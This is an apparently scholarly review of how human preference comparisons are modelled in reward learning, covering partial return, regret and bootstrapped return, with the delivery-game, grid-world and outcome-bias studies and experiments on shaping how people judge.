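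The algorithm first builds a stock of policies and calculates the successor features of each. To estimate $V^*$ and $Q^*$ during training, it looks for the policy in the stock that does best under the current weights. The estimate can be too low, since the stock may not contain an optimal policy, but no policy in the stock can be worth more than an optimal one. In practice, the algorithm replaces the strict maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the best policies, so that it can calculate how a small change in the weights affects the loss. It then estimates the regret of each segment, compares the predicted choices with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

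Knox and colleagues built the stock of policies by drawing reward weights at random and finding an optimal policy for each draw. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. For the main task in their study, this gave policies for 70 reward functions. They removed any policy that was also optimal under the true reward function, because a designer facing a new task would be unlikely to have one.

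### The test on 100 random grid tasks

The identifiability theorem does not show how well the models do with limited data. Knox and colleagues therefore created 100 random tasks in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, with grids ranging from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells. Each grid had one destination and a random mixture of ordinary cells, mildly good or bad cells, and sometimes cells that ended the task in failure. The outcome of every action was certain.

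Both models received the same pairs of segments, each with a random start and three random actions. A simulated judge labelled the pairs by partial return for the partial return model and by regret for the regret model. The researchers then found an optimal policy for each learned reward function and measured its return under the true one. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an optimal policy scores 1.

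| Comparisons per task | Near-optimal with regret (of 100 tasks) | Near-optimal with partial return (of 100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better at every dataset size, whether or not the judges made random errors. The difference in returns was statistically significant at the 5% level in 12 of 14 comparisons, and both exceptions used datasets with only three answers. The advantage comes partly from what the simulated judges knew. To label a pair by regret, a judge must already have solved the task, so each answer contains information about what happens after the segment ends. The test shows how much a learner would gain if people judged by regret, but it doesn't show whether they do.

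Segments that ended early also helped partial return, because they remove the ambiguity about the constant. When Knox and colleagues repeated the test without them, the partial return learner did worse and the regret learner was not noticeably affected. Longer segments helped partial return too, because they contain more of the rewards that their early actions lead to. With error-free judges and segments of 20 steps, the two models performed about equally well.

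In another version of the test, each learner got answers from a judge who used the other measure. Both learners did worse than with answers based on their own measure, but the drop was larger for the regret learner. Assuming regret may therefore be riskier if people do not follow it closely.

### Why the method has been hard to scale

The algorithm needs a suitable set of policies and a short list of features that determine the reward. Both are easy to provide on a small grid. The main delivery task needed only six features, and ordinary planning methods could find an optimal policy for each random reward function. In a complex task, even one good policy may be hard to find, and the features that matter may be unknown.

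Knox and colleagues suggest ways around these problems. The learner could add new policies to the stock as its estimate of the reward improves, or use a neural network to find features. In a small task, each possible transition could instead have its own feature, which would let the learner represent any reward function. But the learner would then have to work out the reward for each transition separately and could not apply what it learned about one rough cell to another.

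Training was also slower and less stable than with partial return. The loss repeatedly fell and then shot up, so the researchers kept the reward function from the point where the loss was lowest. They warn that choosing it this way could lead to overfitting with more features, unless the designers set aside some comparisons to check the result.

They remain optimistic because learning from demonstrations began with the same difficulty. Its early algorithms also had to solve the whole task repeatedly while fitting a reward function, and researchers later found faster methods. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), whose co-authors include Knox, are less hopeful about this approach. They call the existing regret-based algorithms brittle, because the target keeps changing along with the reward function, and consider them unsuitable for tasks more complex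 than the grids researchers had tested them on.

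## What people's comparisons followed in experiments

After tests with simulated judges, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a small delivery game, asked them to choose between clips of it, and checked whether partial return or regret better predicted their choices. Regret did, but both left many choices unexplained.

### The delivery game

The game is played on a 10-by-10 grid. A van moves one cell at a time, and the delivery ends when the van reaches the destination or hits a sheep.

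| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving onto white road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick road | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1 |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1 |
| Reaching the destination | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep | −50 |

The rewards for road, coins and roadblocks are added together, so moving onto a white cell with a coin costs nothing. Coins stay in place after the van has passed, but they can at best cancel the cost of the road, so nobody can make money by driving in circles. A van that tries to drive into a house or off the map stays where it is and is charged only for the road surface. The best plan from every cell is to reach the destination.

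Partial return and regret can rank two clips in opposite orders here. Suppose the van is four steps from the destination, with three brick cells in between and no other short route, and the best possible return from there is 44. In one clip, it crosses the bricks for a partial return of −6 and stops next to the destination, where the best possible return is 50, so the regret is 0. In another, it drives three cells the wrong way along a white road for a partial return of −3 and stops where the best possible return is 41, so the regret is 6. The wrong turn is therefore better by 3 on partial return but worse by 6 on regret.

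The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, so they were bound to break that assumption at least some of the time.

The workers learned the rewards as US dollar amounts and read that the aim was to get the best financial result for the van. They played practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove the van twice on the actual map. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

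They recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $5. They removed 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips.

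These exclusions removed almost two thirds of the participants. They make it more likely that the remaining answers came from people who understood the game, as someone must to judge by regret. The exclusions also removed many obvious mistakes. Of the 85 people who passed the quiz, 41% chose a collision at least once, although under the logistic formula a loss of 50 should make that choice almost impossible.

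### The extra pairs for partial return

The researchers collected the answers in two batches. For the first, they listed every possible three-step segment, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled pairs with a wide range of differences in partial return and in state values. They also deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so pairs drawn at random would probably show a smaller gap between the two models.

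With only this batch, the partial return learner's policy scored −12.7, far below the 0 that random actions score, while the regret learner's policy scored 0.999 out of 1. The partial return learner failed because both clips in a pair always had the same number of steps before any ending, which left the constant discussed earlier undetermined.

The researchers collected the second batch only to help partial return. Some of the new pairs compared a clip that ended the delivery with one that didn't. Others used the fix described earlier, comparing clips that ended at different times. When the researchers later removed only the pairs with early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7 and regret stayed at 0.999.

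The constant would have been just as ambiguous if everyone had judged by partial return, so this failure is not evidence about how people judge. The main results use both batches, which makes the comparison fairer to partial return. The first batch supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 answers. The paper gives 311 for the second, which leaves 64 unaccounted for.

### How well each score predicted the choices

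If people judged only by partial return, the values of a clip's first and last states should make no difference once the partial returns are fixed. The researchers tested this on two groups of clip pairs. The first clip's partial return was exactly 1 lower than the second's in one group and 2 lower in the other. In both groups, people were more likely to choose the first clip the more its state value had improved from start to end relative to the second clip's (rank correlation at least 0.3, $p < 0.0001$). This is the study's most direct evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain people's choices.

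The researchers then calculated each model's cross-entropy loss under the true rewards. They fitted a scale factor for the rewards on nine tenths of the answers, measured the loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth. The table includes a more flexible model from the appendix. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the recorded answer.

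| Model | Mean test loss | Typical probability of the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Logistic-linear | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The gap in loss of about 0.05 between partial return and regret is small for any single choice. Under regret, the recorded answer typically had a probability about 5% higher, 0.56 instead of 0.54. In terms of accuracy, a forecaster who picked a favourite in every pair with the same confidence, and was right as often as that confidence implied, would match the loss of partial return at 69% correct and that of regret at 74%.

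Small differences add up over many answers. If all 1,812 answers were independent, they would be about $10^{37}$ times more likely under regret than under partial return. This figure overstates the evidence, because each person gave dozens of answers and those aren't independent. Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in a few choices.

Compared with guessing, regret lowered the loss by 17% and partial return lowered it by 11%. No model could bring the loss to zero, because a "same" answer adds at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts, and people may disagree about a pair. The data average fewer than 1.5 answers per pair, so they give little indication of how low the loss could go.

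The logistic-linear model predicts at least some of the remainder. It scores a clip by a weighted sum of its start value, partial return and end value, with weights fitted to people's answers. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret in a deterministic task to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the end of the clip nearly as much weight as it has in regret, but the start only about half as much.

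This matters for pairs like the earlier one, in which one agent walks away from a nearby goal and another approaches a distant one. The second agent is better by 4 when scored by regret. With the fitted weights, its advantage shrinks to about 0.5, and the model predicts that people choose it only 54% of the time. People who judged this way would often give an agent credit for a lucky starting position.

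The researchers also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a 10% chance. To their surprise, this did not improve any of the losses. This may be partly because they had already excluded everyone who made the most obvious kind of mistake.

### Policies learned from the answers

Predicting choices better is useful for training only if it leads to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore split the answers randomly into equal shares, fitted a reward function to each share under each model, and found the best policy for each reward function. For regret, they used the successor-feature algorithm described in the previous section.

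The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with shares of about 18 to 91 answers, while both models always did with 181 or more. The regret model still had the higher average return in all but three of these larger shares, and the three exceptions were among the ten shares of 181 answers. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for every share size tested except the smallest.

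The results were less uniform when the researchers tried the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same payoffs. The two models did about equally well when fitted to shares of 18, 181 or 906 answers, or to the full dataset. Regret did better at the other sizes. With shares of 91 or 362 answers, partial return failed to produce a near-optimal policy about twice as often as regret did.

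The appendix also tests the expected return model, which adds the end value to the partial return and ignores the start. Regret matched or beat it at every share size. In this game, then, the main advantage of regret was that it needed fewer answers. With enough answers, and with the extra pairs that fix the constant, partial return also led to good driving.

### What one taught game can show

Because the researchers taught people the rewards, they could check each model against a known reward function. However, the study measured how people apply a reward function they have just learned, and people who judge a robot by their own standards may compare behaviour differently. The practice rounds may also have affected people's comparisons, because the researchers meant them partly to develop a sense of how desirable different behaviours were, which is close to teaching people the value of a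 state.

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors very different instructions. These read "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and for the video games they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. A person who follows this advice ignores both the start value and the end value, and so judges by something close to partial return. We can't tell from the delivery study what those contractors judged by.

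It also doesn't show that people calculate anything like $V^*$. On a map where the best route is hard to find, they may have used a rough substitute, such as whether the van got closer to the destination. This rule would agree with regret on many pairs, because state values on this map mostly fall with distance from the destination, but it would fail where the route that looks quickest is a bad one.

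The evidence is also narrow. It comes from 50 people, whose demographics were not recorded, judging three-step clips from one map. Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including their own.

Later papers have often cited the result without repeating the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for example, gives it as the reason simulated judges should follow regret, and Assmus and colleagues cited it in 2026 as a challenge to partial return. The main new human evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments included untrained control groups and a game with random transitions.

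### Whether luck counts

The delivery game was deterministic, so its 1,812 answers support regret and change in expected return equally. They show that people considered more than the rewards inside the clip, but not whether people would blame a good decision for a bad result.

Psychologists have studied that question outside machine learning. In the five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to students and told them how each had turned out. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. This tendency is known as outcome bias, and Lewis and Simmons (2020) call it pervasive.

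The first of those experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation, and each participant read either that it succeeded or that it failed.

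If we count only years of life and take failure to mean death, the operation has an expected return of $0.92 \times 15 = 13.8$ years, compared with 10 years without it. It is the better choice, so its regret is zero whether it succeeds or fails. The change in expected return is +1.2 years after a success and −13.8 after a failure.

Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. If participants had judged by regret, there would have been no gap. But the average after a failure was still positive, so participants did not judge by the result alone.

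Whether this is a bias depends on what people think they are rating. Most participants thought the outcome should count, giving it more than 4 out of 5 on average. But even the 44 who said it should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

These findings make change in expected return a serious alternative to regret wherever chance is involved. But the replication used only one written medical case, which is very different from a pair of clips, and each participant saw only one outcome. In the original experiment, each person rated the same decision with both outcomes, and some gave it the same rating both times because they remembered their earlier answer. Someone who sees a lucky and an unlucky clip side by side might likewise notice that the choices were the same.

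### Earlier signs that feedback tracks advantage

Before anyone proposed regret as a preference model, researchers had noticed that human feedback often depends on more than the immediate reward. For example, the contractors who judged Enduro clips for Christiano and colleagues gave credit for progress towards overtaking, even though the written guide asked them to look for cars passed. However, they could see the gap to another car closing in the clip, so they may simply have treated that as a good event.

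The same paper reports that fitted reward functions gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually came just before high rewards. With 1,400 comparisons, agents trained on them did slightly better on simulated robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. But a program had labelled those comparisons by partial return. A fitted reward function can therefore reward behaviour for what usually follows it even if the judge does not, so the rewards it assigns are poor evidence of how people judge.

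In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

The researchers told each worker that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The first step of that round was therefore identical in all three groups, and the researchers compared the feedback that workers gave for it.

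| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned mild praise from people who had seen worse and a reprimand from the others. Neither the reward for the step nor its optimal advantage can explain this, because both were the same for all three dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback resembles a different advantage, which compares an action with the learner's current policy $\pi$:

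$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A detour has a positive advantage for a dog that used to cross the green cells, because it is an improvement, and a negative one for a dog that knew the shortest route. The advantage should be zero for the "alright" dog, which did what it had always done, but this dog received the most negative feedback on average. Perhaps the workers were punishing a lack of progress. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, and the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not significant.

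The formula also implies that praise for a good action should fade as the learner adopts it, because $V^{\pi}$ rises until the advantage reaches zero. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, though this may be just because they get tired.

The dog study supports the idea that people judge actions against a standard, but that standard was the learner's usual behaviour, whereas regret uses the best possible behaviour. The two standards can give opposite signs, as they do when a poor learner improves but still falls short of the best. The evidence also comes from ratings of single steps. When people instead compare two actions from the same state, $V^{\pi}$ is the same for both and cancels, so the learner's history may matter less.

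*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined the feedback that 50 people gave to agents in real time. The same person often gave very different scores to stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical but occurred at least 100 time steps apart. The paper takes this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent, but changes in what people expected from the agent could also explain some of the difference.

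### Moments that count more than others

Without discounting, partial return, regret and change in expected return all weight each step in a clip equally, but people may not. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) cites psychological studies showing that contrasts and the most recent moments strongly influence how people rate an experience afterwards, so their ratings do not match a plain sum of its moments. This pattern is known as the peak-end rule.

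The peak-end rule is another possible reason why the end of a clip counted for more than the start in the delivery game. It can't easily account for the whole effect, because it is about good and bad moments that have already happened, and the value of the last state depends on what the van could still earn.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) builds unequal weights into the preference model. A neural network reads the whole segment and gives each step a reward $\hat{r}_t$, which can depend on what happened earlier, and a weight $w_t$. The segment's score is

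$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat{r}_t$$

In a clip of a robot arm moving a cup, for example, the network could give most of the weight to the moment the arm drops it. Trained on real human preferences, the method learned reward functions good enough to train agents on complex navigation, walking and object-handling tasks.

Its success suggests that a plain sum of rewards for separate steps misses something in human judgements, but it doesn't show that regret is wrong. Regret is also a sum of one number per step, the negated optimal advantage, and a network this flexible could learn to output advantages even if they aren't labelled as such.

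## When the person judging has wrong beliefs about the task

To judge by regret, a person has to know what each action leads to and what the best policy would do. Marklund and Van Roy object that in many applications people know neither. They point out that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions people can't make well themselves. If the judge misunderstands the task but the learning algorithm treats their judgments as well informed, it can infer goals the judge doesn't have.

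### The treasure and the edge of the grid

In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, to the edge of the grid. The second shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who knows the edge is a dead end prefers the second clip. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the first.

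For example, suppose the grid is a row of ten cells with the treasure in cell 10. The robot starts in cell 2, and every step has a reward of −1.

| | One step left, to cell 1 | Two steps right, to cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Regret on the real grid | 2 | 0 |
| Regret if the grid wrapped around | 0 | 4 |

A judge who follows regret but believes the grid wraps around picks the step left with probability 0.98. The learner's model of the grid includes a wall, and it treats the judge's answers as if they came from someone who knew about the wall. To fit many such answers, it needs rewards that make moving left the best action near the left edge, such as a high reward for pushing against the wall. A robot trained on those rewards would walk to the wall and push against it forever.

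### Adding the judge's own estimate of the future

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge by the bootstrapped return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here $V$, without a star, is the judge's own estimate of the reward that will follow the last state. In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means using an estimate in place of future rewards. If the estimate is always correct and assumes the best actions, the score becomes the "expected return" that Knox and colleagues considered.

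In the row of ten cells, a judge who believes the row wraps around thinks cell 1 is one step from the treasure and cell 4 is four steps away. The bootstrapped returns are then −2 for the step left and −6 for the two steps right. For a judge who knows about the wall, they are −10 and −8. The two judges have the same reward function but choose differently because their estimates $V$ differ.

The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, using the usual logistic formula and loss. Each function can be a table or a neural network.

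The designers can use the choices to separate the two functions because rewards count at every step, while the estimate counts only once, at the end. Suppose one clip reaches cell 4 in one step and another reaches it in three. Each judge gives cell 4 the same value in both clips, so the estimates cancel and the scores differ by 2, the penalty for the extra steps. Once the designers have inferred the rewards from such pairs, they can infer the estimates from pairs that end in different cells. They can then discard $V$ and train the robot on $r$, using correct knowledge of the grid.

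Regret does not allow this separation, because the judge's beliefs affect the score of every action. Suppose a clip shows the robot pushing against the left wall and staying in cell 1. A judge who believes in wrapping and strictly follows the regret formula gives the push zero regret, even though the clip shows that it failed. Under bootstrapped return, the same judge counts the penalty for the push and values the cell where the robot ended up. A real person might stop believing in wrapping after seeing the clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to judges who update their beliefs as they watch.

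### What the alignment theorem assumes

Marklund and Van Roy also prove what they call the alignment theorem, which relates the short segments people can compare to the whole futures they ultimately care about. In the theorem, these futures never end and may involve chance.

One of the theorem's two axioms is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between futures, so that the person prefers the future with more expected reward in the long run. This excludes goals that no sum of rewards for separate steps can capture.

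The other axiom is that the judge imagines how each segment will continue. The imagined continuation consists of a policy and transition probabilities, either of which may be wrong. The judge prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that starts with it and continues as imagined. The judge must also believe that the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state does not depend on where it starts, which in effect means that the consequences of any segment wear off. This rules out a judge who thinks that a fall could break the robot for good but that a robot that avoids the fall will keep working.

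Given these axioms, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all of the person's preferences between segments. In every such pair, $r$ alone expresses the person's preferences between futures. The person's false beliefs can affect $r$ only by changing its scale or adding the same constant to every reward. Neither change affects how $r$ ranks futures that never end, but the constant can affect the ranking in tasks that end.

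The theorem works even for judges who never make mistakes, because it lets them compare segments of any length. Suppose an agent could repeat the earlier gamble, in which a loss gives −10 and the safe action gives 0. A judge could then compare ten wins and ten losses with twenty safe actions. The gambles total 10 if the prize is 11 and −10 if it is 9, so the judge's choice shows whether gambling is worthwhile. But the proof also uses segments that repeat one action in one state many times, which is impossible in many tasks. Short segments are enough if the judge's errors follow the logistic formula.

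### Two simulated judges with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated judges and no human data. Both judges wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. That corner gave a reward of 1 per step, and all other cells gave 0. Both expected the robot to make progress on 90% of its steps and stay put on the rest. But one judge knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around, so the second judge gave every corner a high value.

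Each segment contained three states, with a random start and random moves between neighbouring cells. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed all pairs of segments that ended in the same cell. The judges chose by bootstrapped return with logistic noise, and the learner fitted $r$ and $V$ to each judge's answers separately. It recovered the same reward function from both judges, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the learned rewards ran from 0 to 1.

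That is a lot of data for 25 cells. One person would need between 12 and 21 hours to make that many comparisons at the three to five seconds each that Christiano and colleagues' contractors averaged. Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first judge's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, probably because the estimates then decided most choices, so the answers contained less information about the rewards.

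When all segments ended in the same cell, the estimates cancelled and learning was faster, especially with the enlarged estimates. Designers who can choose the segments could avoid much of the problem this way, but in a task with many states, few pairs will end in the same one.

The simulated judges followed the model that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the fitting works, not that people judge this way.

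### What happens if the learner assumes the wrong score

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when people judge by one score and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons guarantee a reward function that matches the person's goals. The results for people who judge by regret assume that the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
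|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table. It handles judges who use partial return because the learner can set $V$ to zero everywhere. But it does not help with judges who follow regret and have wrong beliefs. In the treasure example, such a judge would still cause the learner to reward pushing against the wall. The case for bootstrapped return depends on how people judge, which can't be determined from a theoretical comparison.

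Learning rewards by assuming that people judge by partial return can fail even if the judge's estimates are correct. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another has 0.5. The first clip shows the worse action followed by a state worth 1, and the second shows the better action followed by a state worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of the state that follows gives bootstrapped returns of 1 and −0.5, so the judge picks the first clip 82% of the time. If the learner is trained on this pair often enough, it assigns the worse action the higher reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later studied how much harm this confusion of reward and value can do in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

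Marklund and Van Roy use a task with a good state and a bad state to show how assuming that people judge by regret can fail. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. With a small penalty of 0.1 for staying in the good state, the rewards are as follows.

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 |

The best policy is to stay in the good state, which gives a reward of −0.1 per step. Someone who judges one-step clips by partial return slightly prefers moving out of the good state, because moving gives 0 and staying gives −0.1. A learner that assumes regret treats this preference as already accounting for what happens next, so it infers that moving is the better action. The agent then leaves the good state whenever it is there. In the bad state, the judge is indifferent between the two actions, so their preferences give the learner no evidence that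 going back is better. The agent's average reward is −0.5 per step if it keeps moving back and forth, and −1 if it stays in the bad state.

### Competent judges or a more flexible model

A defender of regret can reply that designers should choose judges who understand the task. All three learners in the table succeed when the judge follows regret and has correct beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy show that such a judge does not have to know the best policy and can instead measure actions against some fixed policy, as long as the learner knows which one. Designers can also teach people the task, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence which score people use.

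This reply works well for a small game with known rules, but it is much weaker for tasks where even experts disagree about the best action.

One drawback of bootstrapped return is that the learner has to fit a second function, which the designers then throw away. In a table for 25 states and five actions, this function adds only 25 values to the 125 rewards, but the simulation suggests that fitting it can require many more comparisons.

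The score also doesn't depend on where a segment starts, although the start affected people's choices in the delivery game. Marklund and Van Roy note that the learner could fit an extra function for the start state, which would make deterministic regret a special case of their model.

Their theory also assumes that the person's rewards depend on states that the learner can observe. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, lists this as an open problem, because people may keep track of a situation differently from the learner. For example, someone watching a delivery van might care how long the customer has waited, while the learner records only the van's position.

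### Experiments that changed what people believed

The 2024 paper had no human data, but later experiments have found that beliefs affect people's feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people, who helped plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

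Participants then compared pairs of routes, corrected routes and placed obstacles to make the elf replan. Those who had read that the ground was stable thought slipping less likely, and their feedback favoured routes closer to the holes. The researchers estimate that the change in belief shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.33 on icy ones. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. The instructions also affected feedback in a way that the measured beliefs did not explain, so some participants may have followed what they took to be a hint.

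The trial supports the general objection but does not test bootstrapped return. Its participants worried about slipping during the planned route, whereas $V$ covers only what happens after a segment ends. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues that beliefs about transitions play no role when people compare trajectories that have already happened. This is true of someone who judges by partial return, and the trial provides no evidence against it because its routes were only planned.

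An earlier study, *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020), shows how such beliefs can distort the learned reward. People rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but made it more likely to spill. People who saw a humanoid robot expected more spills with the umbrella than people who saw a plainer mobile robot, although the researchers had programmed the opposite. They also cared more about their robot getting wet.

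A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together recovered this difference in concern. When the researchers made the same method assume correct beliefs, it found the opposite difference. However, each group had only 12 valid participants, and Gong and Zhang acknowledge that inferring both makes it harder to find a unique answer. The error in the inferred reward also depends on how much a false belief changes behaviour. In simulations with demonstrations instead of ratings, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found only small errors when the demonstrator's false beliefs barely changed their policy.

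People can also be wrong about the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it crashing. A control group saw neither. All three groups then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. The people who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

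Dandekar and colleagues propose replacing $A^*$ in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the judge expects the agent to follow after training. They argue that even a judge who knows the best policy may give harmful answers by assuming the agent will follow it. For example, a short road along a cliff is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for one who makes mistakes.

The test used a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, simulated judges and an agent whose rate of random actions varied. When the agent never acted at random, judges who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for judges who expected random actions half the time. When half of the agent's actions were random, judges who expected this also did better than judges who assumed perfect control (−7.36 compared with −8.45). With 10% random actions, however, judges who assumed perfect control produced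 a higher return (3.11) than judges with accurate beliefs (1.47).

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they compare clips. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead aims to model the judge's beliefs. It proves that a complete model would remove the ambiguity those beliefs cause, though in practice nobody knows the true model. *RLHS* (2025) reduces the need for people to predict the future by showing them simulated outcomes before they judge. In simulations and human experiments, AI advisers trained this way served users better than advisers trained on users' immediate reactions.

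## How training and question wording change what people judge by

When people's choices don't fit the preference model that an algorithm assumes, its designers can look for a better model or try to change how people compare behaviour so that their choices fit the current one. Knox and colleagues had suspected that the second approach was possible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it in five experiments. They reported three in January 2025 and added two in an April 2026 revision.

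Designers have two reasons to use training or question wording to get people to judge as a model assumes. First, any simple model will leave some choices unexplained, because people differ and respond to things that are hard to model. Second, even designers who knew exactly how people judge might want them to judge by a different score, for example because it is easier to learn from or needs fewer answers.

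All five experiments used small grid games like the delivery game described earlier. The researchers taught participants the rewards, then had them compare pairs of three-step clips. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a group that they tried to influence towards judging by a target score. The table shows how often each group's answers matched those of a strict judge who always favours the clip with the better target score. The last column shows whether the influenced group's answers led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's, when the learner assumed that people judged by the target score.

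| Experiment | Target score | Match, control group | Match, influenced group | Better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Score displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Score taught | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Score taught | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Score taught, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
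| Score taught, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Question changed | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question changed | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Question changed, random transitions | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| Question changed, random transitions | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The last column is less certain than the others because the researchers filled it in by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test. They also produced each curve by splitting one group's answers in many different ways, so it reuses the same few people's answers.

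### Displaying the score beside each clip

In the simplest experiment, two of the three groups saw a target score on the comparison screen. The partial return group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score", and the rewards that made it up. The regret group saw each clip's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two best possible scores used to calculate it. The control group saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, and all three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

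The partial return group had 39 people, the regret group 43 and the control group 42. A second round of recruitment brought the totals to 64, 65 and 50, and added pairs with early endings to help the partial return learner.

Both displays made the answers fit their target model significantly better ($p < 0.01$), but people still went against the score on the screen in about a quarter of their answers. The answers also led to better policies, although with the largest training sets the partial return learner did equally well with the control group's answers.

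Each model fitted the answers of one group best, and that was the group that had seen the model's score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from this that the displays did more than help people understand the rewards. If that were their only effect, both models should have fitted the same group best.

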